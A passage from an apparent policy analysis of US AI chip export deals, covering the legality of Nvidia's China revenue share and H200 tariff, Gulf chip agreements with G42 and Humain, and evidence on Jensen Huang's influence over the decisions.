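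Another possible defence is that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay. Courts have been sceptical of this argument when the official who receives the money also decides whether to grant permission. In *Suwannee Steamship Co. v. United States* (1960), a shipping company paid for official approval to transfer a ship abroad, and the Court of Claims allowed it to recover the money because no statute authorised the charge. The H20 arrangement looks quite similar.

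The fee ban is less of a threat to the H200 tariff. Customs officers collect the tariff under a different statute, and the importer would owe it whether or not BIS had charged for the licence. A challenger would have to argue that the licence forces the company to owe the tariff, so that the two together amount to a fee. The argument makes sense economically, but to accept it, a court would have to treat separate legal documents as one.

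### The Export Clause

The Constitution also limits export payments. Its Export Clause provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". The clause binds Congress as well as the President, so a new statute could authorise a licence fee but not an export tax.

The Supreme Court has enforced the clause strictly. In *United States v. IBM* (1996), it struck down a tax on insurance for goods on their way abroad, and refused to exempt taxes that treat exports no worse than other goods. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the government defended a harbour charge of 0.125% of a cargo's value as a fee for port services. The Court unanimously held that the charge was a tax as applied to exports, because the value of a cargo does not reflect how much the exporter uses the port. A payment of 15% of revenue has even less connection with the cost of processing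 a licence.

The clause does allow genuine fees for services. In *Pace v. Burgess* (1876), the Court upheld a small charge for stamps on tobacco packages bound for export because it paid for a system to prevent fraud. The Court has also allowed general taxes that also fall on exporters, such as the income tax in *Peck & Co. v. Lowe* (1918). The government could compare the 15% payment to an income tax, since a company would pay it out of money it had already earned. But Congress imposed the income tax on businesses in general, while the 15% applied to particular exports by two companies.

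It is harder to show that the H20 was exported "from any State", as the Export Clause requires. Nvidia has its chips made in Taiwan, and if it shipped H20s to China without bringing them to the United States, the clause may not apply. The lack of statutory authority is therefore the better argument against the 15% payment.

Unlike the H20, the H200 does ship to China from the United States, because BIS's rule requires it. A 25% tax on the chips' departure would almost certainly be unconstitutional. The administration instead taxes them when they arrive in the United States. CNAS noted that requiring the chips to be tested in the United States might plausibly get around the constitutional limit.

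### Is the tariff an export tax in disguise?

The government's case is that section 232 covers imports, the H200 is an import when it arrives, and nothing in the Constitution entitles an importer to a refund on re-export. The Supreme Court held in *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976) that section 232 lets the President charge fees on imports as well as set quotas. Lower courts have since given presidents broad discretion to decide what threatens national security.

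The government could also cite *Cornell v. Coyne* (1904), in which the Court upheld a manufacturing tax on filled cheese, which is made with other fats in place of butterfat, even when it was made for export. The tax fell on all filled cheese before anyone exported it, and a tariff likewise falls on a chip before it leaves for China.

The comparison is imperfect because cheesemakers also paid the tax on what they sold at home, while the chip tariff exempts most domestic uses. In *Fairbank v. United States* (1901), the Court struck down a stamp tax on export shipping documents because it was in effect a tax on the goods. A judge who took that approach would have plenty of evidence that the chip tariff is in effect a tax on exports. Trump promised the 25% as a payment for sales to China, and the tariff's bands fit the two chips that BIS had just opened to case-by-case review. The tariff also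 began on the same day as the BIS rule, and the proclamation rules out the usual refund of duties on re-exported goods.

The tariff also fits poorly with the proclamation's stated purpose of making the United States less dependent on imported chips, because chips that stop at an American laboratory on their way to China do not increase that dependence. The duty may be meant to discourage such shipments, but the administration's other rule requires them.

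The tariff would probably survive a challenge based on section 232 alone, since courts rarely question a president's judgement about national security. The outcome of an Export Clause challenge seems much less certain, because the Supreme Court has not shown the same deference in Export Clause cases.

### Who could go to court

Nvidia could sue most easily, because a company that has paid a tariff has lost money and therefore has standing, the legal right to bring a case. It would usually have two years to bring a tariff claim in the Court of International Trade. A company that had paid 15% under the earlier arrangement would have six years to seek a refund in the Court of Federal Claims.

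But Nvidia and AMD need licences from the government they would be suing, and winning might end the sales as well as the payment. The $9 million Nvidia could have owed on the H20 would hardly justify a lawsuit.

Other possible challengers have weaker claims. Chinese buyers would struggle to show that the tariff harmed them, because Nvidia says it has not passed on the cost. Taxpayers generally can't sue over government policy that affects everyone, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) that individual members of Congress usually can't sue over a loss of legislative power. Shareholders would first have to overcome the company's decision not to sue. A rival chipmaker that was refused a licence by BIS might have a better argument if it could show that it lost business.

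The 2018 Act is a further obstacle to a lawsuit because it exempts export control decisions from the usual law on court review of agencies. Challengers could still bring constitutional claims or claims that officials took money illegally. Neither payment appears to have led to a lawsuit by early December 2026.

### What Nvidia sold and what the government collected

The H200 sales began very slowly. In February 2026 the US government granted Nvidia a licence to sell small amounts to specific customers in China, but Nvidia did not know whether China would let the chips in. According to CNAS, Chinese customs officers had reportedly told agents in January that H200s could not enter the country, while other officials told technology companies not to buy them "unless necessary". Beijing never published a formal ban, so it could adjust the restrictions as it liked.

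In the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia earned less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, or less than about $890 million, from shipments of H200s and related chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

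Beijing loosened its restrictions in August by granting import licences case by case. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the internet company Tencent received the first deliveries, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, wrote that each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland. That meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

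At the end of August, Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026). It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter to 25 October. This was by far its best quarter under the policy, but the sales were only about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue it reported for that quarter.

On 17 November Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned that month, said Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. By then the United States had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Several large internet companies had each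 obtained about 10,000 H200s, and around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported less than $3.3 billion in sales over the two quarters, or less than $5,500 per stored chip, but an H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of these chips as sold, or the estimate may be too high.

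No official total for the tariff receipts seems to be public. Nvidia's reported sales suggest receipts of at most roughly $800 million if the customs value was the full selling price, or about $200 million if it was a quarter of that price. The total could be several times higher if the stored chips had all gone through American laboratories, because an importer owes the duty when chips arrive in the United States, whether or not it later sells them.

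### The security case and the administration's reply

CNAS made a detailed case against the sales in January 2026. It estimated that Chinese factories would produce the equivalent of about 390,000 H200s that year, so the permitted exports of almost 900,000 could more than triple China's new supply. Those exports would also provide nearly as much computing power as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and enough to train models as good as the leading American ones. Chinese AI companies had named the shortage of chips as their main constraint.

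CNAS also doubted that the conditions on buyers would work. Once a chip is in China, its owner can easily move it or rent it out. Chinese law requires companies to help the armed forces and security services, so a company such as Alibaba is unlikely to report a military customer to the United States. The think tank gave the example of Sophgo, a Chinese company that Huawei probably used as a front to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC despite American sanctions.

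BIS replies only briefly in the rule's introduction, where it says that the policy is necessary for American leadership in AI and that the conditions should prevent China's computing power from exceeding America's. Officials have made a fuller argument in public. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough to keep its developers "addicted" to American technology, while holding back the best chips. The argument is that if Chinese companies can buy from Nvidia, Huawei will earn less and have less money to improve its own chips.

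Lutnick was defending sales of the H20, which he described as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. His argument for keeping China dependent on American technology is weaker for the H200, which has more than six times the processing power. The policy also needs China's cooperation, and China has mostly not cooperated. Its government restricted purchases to reduce that dependence, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power.

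The same restrictions have made the sales much less dangerous than CNAS feared. If each chip sold for $25,000, Nvidia's reported sales would amount to at most about 130,000 chips, or some 15% of the limit that CNAS calculated. CNAS also accepted that the American lead would grow if American computing power kept tripling every year while exports to China stayed fixed. It worried more that chipmakers would use the H200 as a precedent and ask to sell Blackwell chips on similar terms.

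## What did the Gulf governments promise in return for chips?

The United States has let Gulf companies buy the Blackwell chips that it withholds from China, and it has mainly asked for investment instead of a share of the revenue. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) promised to fund as much data-centre capacity in the United States as it has at home, and to tighten its protections against diversion. Saudi Arabia pledged more generally to invest $600 billion. Companies in both countries also accepted security conditions. But the full agreements and licences do not seem to be public, so most of what outsiders know about the conditions comes from press releases.

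### The May 2025 agreement with the UAE

Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, announced the main agreement in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025, two days after BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. Its core is a data-centre campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. G42, an AI company backed by the Abu Dhabi government, will build the campus, and American companies will operate the data centres, according to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first gigawatt includes Stargate UAE, a cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank (G42, 2025).

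According to *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), a White House fact sheet, the UAE committed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres at least as large and as powerful as its own. It also agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with strong protections against diversion.

The matching promise is the clearest thing the United States got for its chips, but the UAE could probably meet it cheaply. A loan to a project that American companies would have built anyway might count as "finance". The fact sheet also sets no deadline. The two governments agreed to form a working group within 30 days to monitor progress, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025). There seems to be no public tally of the matching data centres.

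The larger pledges have less to do with chips. The UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion over ten years in March 2025, two months before the AI agreement. That is $140 billion a year, four times the $35 billion that the White House reported for all Emirati direct investment in the United States in 2023.

The $200 billion in the fact sheet's title is also doubtful. The largest figure in its list of deals is $181 billion for a cloud project involving Amazon, but that is a forecast of what the project will add to the UAE's own digital economy by 2033. The other figures total $78.5 billion, although the White House listed only some of the deals.

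Besides promising chips, the United States agreed to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the country, so some of the investment the UAE offered was also something the UAE wanted.

### How many chips

The official announcements of May 2025 did not specify how many chips would be supplied. Reuters' sources put the number at up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, starting in 2025, according to the Arab Times. G42 would reportedly get 20% of them, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. The rest would presumably go to American companies, because the Commerce Department said the campus's computing power was for American cloud firms and approved providers.

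A later Saudi plan gives a rough idea of the scale. In October 2026 Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced about 27,000 Nvidia chips and up to 84 megawatts of capacity:

84,000 kilowatts ÷ 27,000 ≈ 3.1 kilowatts per chip

At that rate, 500,000 chips would need about 1.6 gigawatts, and deliveries on that scale would fill the Abu Dhabi campus in just over three years. The licences BIS granted to the Gulf companies covered far fewer chips.

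### From announcement to delivery

*UAE and US working to 'get chips moving' after AI deal* (Combs, 2025) reported that officials were still trying to start the shipments in late July 2025. On 19 November, while Trump was hosting the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, in Washington, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell product at the time. The wording of the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* leaves some doubt about whether the companies had to share that number, but Hawkins reported for Bloomberg that each would get 35,000 (*US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*).

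The official statements do not explain the six-month wait, but the UAE's ambassador to Washington may have hinted at a reason on the day of the approval. His *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025) mentions Emirati investment in American data centres, energy and chip factories, which suggests that investment was still part of the talks.

A GB300 does about 15,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 60,000:

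35,000 × 60,000 = 2.1 billion TPP

Each approval was more than two and a half times the Diffusion Rule's three-year national cap on ordinary licences, but small compared with the companies' plans. G42 was approved for about a third of its reported share for one year. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain said the same day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Its approval covered about 6% of that number.

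The UAE received its first batch of chips in May 2026, a year after the agreement. Lokmat Times' *UAE-US AI partnership sets 'global benchmark' for secure tech cooperation* reported the ambassador's announcement and said the campus's first 200 megawatts would come online soon. The embassy's website gives a higher figure of 500 megawatts in 2026.

### The July 2026 exemption

On 10 July 2026 BIS stopped requiring licences for the main buyers in the UAE. The final rule, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), moves the country into a group of close partners and lets these buyers import advanced chips without a licence:

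- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies;
- G42 and its cloud business, Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Other companies in the UAE still need a licence. BIS also promised to review "favorably" any applications for chips and servers that involve MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm, and gave no specific reason for singling it out.

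The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. To keep it, they must "become U.S. companies" or apply for a new approval. BIS did not explain in the rule what would make G42 an American company. If moving its headquarters is enough, the Abu Dhabi government could keep controlling the company.

Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The rule does not mention the Defense Department, which normally helps evaluate chip licences.

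BIS issued all this as a regulation, but the regulation names companies, so it looks a lot like a deal. It is less clear what the United States got this time. BIS cited the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran in 2026, and The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war* presented the chips as a reward for that help. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also linked the change to the UAE's growing importance in American strategy towards Iran. But Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, considered it unclear what the United States had received. A reward for past help also gives Washington less leverage than a condition on future conduct.

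Saudi Arabia got no such exemption in the July rule. Humain's October 2026 plan includes 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Humain is also a partner in a 500-megawatt data centre that Elon Musk announced in November 2025 for his company xAI.

The turmoil at Nvidia in November 2026 then made both countries' prospects less certain. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told Hancock that the G42 and Humain deals would survive Huang's departure because they rest on agreements between governments. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honour its contracts but pay more attention to checks on how customers use the chips. The Gulf governments' more immediate worry was that Washington would approve exports more slowly.

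### Which security conditions are public

The only public terms for Saudi Arabia are in two sentences of the Commerce Department's November 2025 statement. According to the statement, Humain must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS was discussing with the company, and BIS would monitor compliance. Hawkins's sources would not describe the specific conditions for either company.

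Much more is public about the UAE's promises, though mainly in summaries by people who want the deal to succeed. Two weeks after the agreement, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) promised audits and government oversight. In February 2026, G42 announced its own plan for tracking chips. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* reported in 2025 that G42 had begun removing Chinese hardware under American pressure, while Huawei and Alibaba Cloud still operated elsewhere in the country.

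| Condition | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| American companies operate the campus's data centres | Commerce Department, May 2025 | Announced; agreement not public |
| Computing power is for American cloud firms and approved providers, with identity checks on customers | Commerce Department, May 2025 | Announced; agreement not public |
| Regular audits, outside validation and oversight by both governments | Al Otaiba, May 2025 | Ambassador's summary |
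| Security and reporting requirements for G42 and Humain | Commerce Department, November 2025 | Details secret |
| Access controls, staff screening, activity logs and separation of systems | G42, February 2026 | Company's summary |
| Checks on chip location and tracking of chip use | G42, February 2026 | Voluntary plan |
| Licence needed for buyers headquartered in China, even in the UAE | BIS | Published and binding |
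| Removal of Chinese equipment | KSL, 2025 | Reported; no public ban |
| Tamper check on the chips | None | No public condition |

G42 keeps the American chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a set of secure facilities that it says it developed under the guidance of both governments. The controls follow the principles of a US government catalogue of security measures. Many of them resemble the conditions that the Diffusion Rule would have set for data-centre operators, but BIS published those conditions, so outsiders could have checked whether an operator met them.

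The February plan comes closest to location verification. G42 said it intended to verify where its American chips are and who physically controls them, and to let officials continuously see how it uses them. It also planned to cryptographically track the work on its clusters down to individual tokens, the small chunks of text that language models process. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, called this a pilot for a possible model "on a voluntary basis", according to The National (2026).

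G42 did not explain how it would establish a chip's location, or whether the chip itself or the data centre's software would do this. The difference matters because G42 runs the machines, and an operator that wanted to hide something could change the software if nothing else reported the location. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes the system as a pilot that already gives American partners real-time visibility, which goes further than the company's own announcement.

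The July exemption weakened the security terms by removing the need for a licence, to which BIS could have attached conditions. The conditions on the November 2025 approvals presumably still cover the chips that G42 bought under them, and the unpublished agreement between the governments may impose other duties. But the July rule requires no location check, tamper check or audit for chips that G42 buys under the exemption. BIS could ask for some of these when the exemption expires in April 2027.

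As written, the January rule for China is much stricter than the July rule that covers G42. Exporters of H200s to China must meet conditions on testing, American supply and customer screening. The July rule sets no equivalent requirements for exporting GB300s to G42, although a GB300 has nearly four times the TPP of an H200. The difference reflects a judgement about who can be trusted, and the case for the Gulf deals depends largely on whether that judgement is right.

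### The case for the deals

Supporters argue that Gulf countries will build large AI data centres anyway, and that the United States gains if they use American chips and operators. The Middle East Institute (2026) described the November approvals as part of a wider "Compute Diplomacy" and as a regulatory precedent for working with other countries on AI. Soliman has argued elsewhere that a Gulf computing industry tied to American firms could outgrow China's efforts to sell AI across the Middle East, Africa and South Asia.

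The Gulf also has the money and electricity that AI companies need in huge quantities. According to the Commerce Department, American cloud firms could offer fast services from Abu Dhabi to the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 3,200 kilometres. Brett McGurk, a former White House official, has said he doesn't know how the United States could win the AI race without partners that have capital and ready access to energy. He now advises Cisco, one of the companies in the Abu Dhabi project.

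American operators are probably the best safeguard in the agreement. Microsoft or Oracle would have its own staff on site and would risk its American business if it let chips go missing. This protection is weaker where G42 runs the chips itself, as it may with its reported fifth of the quota.

The UAE can also point to earlier security commitments and investments in the US chip industry. G42 and Microsoft signed a $1.5 billion partnership in 2024 with binding rules on cybersecurity and export controls, and Emirati money has long backed GlobalFoundries, an American manufacturer of chips for the US military. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argued that the July exemption would improve security (Combs 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

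### Diversion, remote access and offshoring

Moving thousands of GB300s out of Abu Dhabi would be difficult. Nvidia sells them in racks that weigh more than a tonne and need liquid cooling, and American companies would notice if racks went missing from a building they run. Diversion is a more serious risk for smaller orders at less visible sites.

Remote access is harder to prevent. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reported that critics fear Emirati computing power could end up rented to Beijing. Location checks would not catch such rentals. The identity checks in the May 2025 agreement are meant to address this, but how well they work depends on rules that only the two governments and the companies can read.

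Published law covers part of the gap. The 2023 licence requirement for companies headquartered in China also applies in the UAE, as Mondaq explains. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access probably applies to G42 as well, because the July exemption does not override licence requirements based on who will use the chips and for what. But the November rule depends on what the exporter knows, and a Chinese customer could conceal itself by using a company registered elsewhere.

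Critics also object to offshoring, where computing power that could have been in the United States ends up abroad. Chip production is limited, so a GB300 in Abu Dhabi may be one that an American data centre did not get. The matching promise addresses this objection only if the UAE pays for American data centres that would not otherwise exist. BIS said the July rule would not compromise data centre construction in the United States, but it set no supply condition to ensure this.

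Chips abroad are also more exposed to war. In late November 2026 the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs condemned an attempt by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen allied with Iran, to strike several areas of Saudi Arabia. A 5-gigawatt campus would be an obvious target in a conflict, and security conditions on the operator can do little to reduce that risk.

If a Gulf government broke its promises, the United States could stop further sales, but it could not easily get back the chips it had already sent. The threat to stop sales is real because the UAE needs new chips every few years to keep up. The threat is weaker if Washington is unwilling to carry it out, and a country that hosts American forces and helps in a war against Iran has some reason to expect leniency.

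### The World Liberty Financial allegations

Some Democrats in Congress allege that the UAE also got its chips by enriching the president's family. According to International Business Times UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026), investors backed by the Emirati royal family reportedly paid $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump and his sons launched in September 2024.

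The timing attracted attention. According to a January 2026 press report quoted in *Senate Democrats Demand Hearing on Trump's UAE Crypto Deal* (2026), a post on the forum Drudge Retort, the two sides signed in secret four days before Trump's inauguration. The buyers would pay half the money up front, and $187 million of that would go to Trump family entities. The buyers acted for Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE president's brother and national security adviser, who also chairs G42, the company that wanted the chips.

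MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, brought World Liberty more business by using its digital currency, USD1, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). USD1 is a stablecoin, a token meant to be worth one dollar. The issuer of a stablecoin takes in dollars, invests them and usually keeps the interest. At 4% interest, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as the holder kept the tokens.

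In a staff analysis, *Professionalized Corruption* (2026), Democrats on the House Oversight Committee accused Trump of profiting from foreign interests. In June 2026 four Democratic senators demanded hearings, and IANS's *US Senate Democrats allege UAE investments influenced Trump policy* (2026) reported their claim that a series of favourable decisions had followed the investment. After BIS promised in July to favour MGX's applications, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Lutnick to testify about the rule.

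World Liberty has denied that the investment had anything to do with chip policy. Trump told reporters in February 2026 that he did not know about it and that his sons were handling the business. The White House has said he has no conflict of interest.

The evidence of a trade is circumstantial. Saudi Arabia's Humain got the same number of chips on the same day as G42, although the reported stake was Emirati, which suggests that the November 2025 approvals had other causes. The July 2026 rule is harder to explain without a trade, because it favoured only the UAE and named MGX, though the administration could cite the UAE's help against Iran as the reason. Even without proof of a trade, the president would have a conflict of interest if the reports are right that his family received money from a foreign official whose company needed his administration's permission to buy chips. The licence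 terms are secret, which makes it harder to check whether G42 got easier conditions than another buyer would have.

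## Who shaped the decisions: chief executives, White House advisers or bargaining with Beijing?

Jensen Huang's personal access to Trump probably helped Nvidia win the H20 and H200 deals, and it affected the price. But it doesn't explain everything, because Trump also refused Huang several times. Trade bargaining with Beijing fits the H20 decisions at least as well. On the H200, officials seem to have accepted the argument that China should stay dependent on American chips, though Huang was one of the main people making that argument.

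Some critics give access much more weight. At the Senate hearing of 3 December 2026, Elizabeth Warren said Huang had put national security at risk for profit and asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She answered that he had friends in the administration who stood to make a lot of money.

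### The contacts and the decisions

| Decision | Nearest public contact with Huang | Relations with China | Outcome for Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement for the H20, 9 April 2025 | Dinner at Mar-a-Lago, early April | China had restricted rare earths days earlier | Lost |
| Promise of H20 licences, 14 July 2025 | White House meeting, 10 July | Trade truce agreed in London in June | Won |
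| First H20 licences, about 8 August 2025 | White House meeting, 6 August | Truce due to expire on 12 August | Won, for a 15% share |
| No Blackwell sales to China, early November 2025 | Requests to Trump, dates unclear | Trump met Xi on 30 October | Lost |
| H200 approval, 8 December 2025 | Meeting with Trump, 3 December | One-year truce in force | Won, for a 25% payment |
| Curbs on diversion, 5 November 2026 | Medal ceremony, 8 October | Truce extension under way | Lost, though nothing had happened by 11 November |

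The first case shows how reports based on anonymous sources can mislead. In early April 2025 Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where a seat reportedly cost $1 million. Unnamed sources then told NPR that the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the H20. But Nvidia disclosed a few days later that the government had told it on 9 April, the day NPR published the story, that it would need a licence to export the chip. Anyone relying on the dinner and NPR's report would have wrongly concluded that Huang's access to Trump had prevented the restriction.

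Huang publicly criticised the restriction in Taipei that May, calling export control a failure and comparing the H20 write-off in size to whole semiconductor companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025). He met Trump on 10 July, and four days later Nvidia announced that the government would grant licences. The New York Times reported that Huang had worked with David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, to change the president's mind.

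Two sources told Reuters that BIS had issued no H20 licences by the end of July, according to Maritime Professional's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025). Huang met Trump again on 6 August, and the Financial Times reported that BIS began issuing licences two days later. This is some of the better evidence that Huang's access to Trump mattered, since the policy had already changed and only the licences were outstanding.

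Huang's request to sell Blackwell chips to China did not succeed. In August 2025 Trump said he might let Nvidia sell China a weakened version, and in late October he said he would raise the chip with Xi. After their summit in South Korea, ABC News reported, Trump said they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, but not Blackwell. Unnamed sources told The Wall Street Journal that Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had all advised against Huang's request.

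Nvidia's Jensen Huang met Trump behind closed doors on 3 December 2025 (Brown, 2025), five days before the H200 approval. Huang said they had discussed export controls but gave no specifics (Taipei Times, 2025).

The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. Huang has testified that he spoke to Trump only a handful of times a year. Even if they had ten contacts a year at random times, a given five-day period would include one about 13% of the time. The chance of a contact in the five days before both the July and December decisions would be under 2%.

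But officials were already discussing H200 sales before the December meeting, so the pending decision may have prompted the meeting. The dates also can't show what Trump would have done if he hadn't met Huang.

AMD is a rough comparison for Nvidia, and it got nearly the same terms on both occasions. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, attended group events with Trump, such as the Saudi investment forum in Riyadh in May 2025, but there is much less public evidence that she met him privately. Either private access mattered less than Huang's critics think, or AMD benefited from his lobbying without having to do much of its own.

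### What Huang said under oath

The most direct evidence of influence comes from Huang's sworn interview with two House committees on 1 December 2026, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee made public three days later in *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). According to Cameron (2026), in *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, Trump personally negotiated the H200 payment with Huang. Trump asked for 50% of the proceeds, Huang offered 15%, and they settled on 25%. Huang has no obvious reason to exaggerate his role, since his critics can use it against him.

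This testimony establishes that a chief executive helped set the terms of an export policy in direct talks with the president. It is much weaker evidence of who first proposed the sales or whether Trump would have approved them anyway. Huang said that Trump saw the sales as an "opportunity for the United States".

The rest of his account is hard to check. Huang named Trump and Lutnick as his two main contacts in the administration and said that he generally took the president's calls alone (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony*). He routinely deletes text messages and could not recall whether he had deleted any texts with either man. Federal law requires officials to preserve records of official business, so the government may have copies. The Wall Street Journal's *Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang’s Marathon Interview With Lawmakers*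 (2026) described him as largely evasive but found that his answers revealed a close relationship with the White House.

Huang also confirmed that Nvidia gave $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom project. He said the White House had asked for the money, but that he did not know who made the request. The donation is a good reason to worry about a conflict of interest, but nobody has produced evidence that Trump granted a licence in return.

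In November 2026 Huang resigned during a chip-smuggling scandal, and Nvidia's board brought him back 11 days later. He told senators that Trump had called him twice during his absence (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He also said that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have administration officials give the board assurances about his return. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat who had questioned Huang in private, gave a stronger version, in which Huang said that Vance had urged the board to reinstate him (Lotz, 2026, *Huang told lawmakers Vance urged Nvidia board to reinstate him*).

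The White House confirmed that Trump was "totally involved" in Huang's reinstatement. This is strong evidence of how close the two men were in late 2026, but weak evidence about decisions Trump had made a year earlier. Trump's involvement may also have given him more influence over Nvidia, since Huang partly owes him his job.

### The case for keeping China dependent

Sacks, like Lutnick, defended the sales on the grounds that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Much of that dependence comes from software. Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its chips, and moving to Huawei's Ascend chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. If the United States keeps Nvidia out of China, Chinese developers have to do this work. Huawei then gets revenue and bug reports from them, which helps it build a product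 that competes with Nvidia in other countries.

The argument favours selling China a chip slightly better than Huawei's best and holding back anything much better. It therefore explains why Trump approved the H200 but refused Blackwell, which access does not explain. It also implies that the permitted chip should improve as Huawei's products do.

Officials apparently did look at Huawei before approving the H200. In a December 2025 letter to Lutnick, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), which investigates competition with the Chinese Communist Party, quoted a press account of their assessment. They had reportedly found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which uses Blackwell chips. The numbers in the names are the numbers of AI chips in each system:

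72 ÷ 384 ≈ 0.19

If the two systems perform equally, each Huawei chip does about a fifth of the work of a Blackwell chip. Huawei can compensate by using more chips, but each system then needs far more factory capacity and electricity.

The main reply to Sacks also rests on limited factory capacity. If Huawei can already sell every chip it can make, an Nvidia sale takes no business from it and China gains more computing power. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House hearing in January 2026 that H200 sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Beijing's import restrictions also protect Huawei's market, and Sacks himself told Bloomberg in December 2025 that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted semiconductor independence.

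The reply seems stronger than Sacks's argument as long as Huawei is short of factory capacity. If Chinese production grows enough to meet demand, Nvidia's sales would start to displace Huawei's, and his argument would be stronger.

Even a bad argument can explain a decision if the people in charge believed it, and Huang had largely convinced Trump and Lutnick of the dependence argument, according to *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026). This explanation doesn't really compete with the one based on access, because access let Huang make the argument to the two people whose opinions mattered most.

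### Bargaining over rare earths

Rare earths are metals that manufacturers need to make strong magnets for products such as cars, missiles and wind turbines. China dominates their refining, and it put export controls on some of them in April 2025 and expanded the controls that October, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). American factories could not quickly find other suppliers, so Beijing could offer access to rare earths in exchange for looser chip controls.

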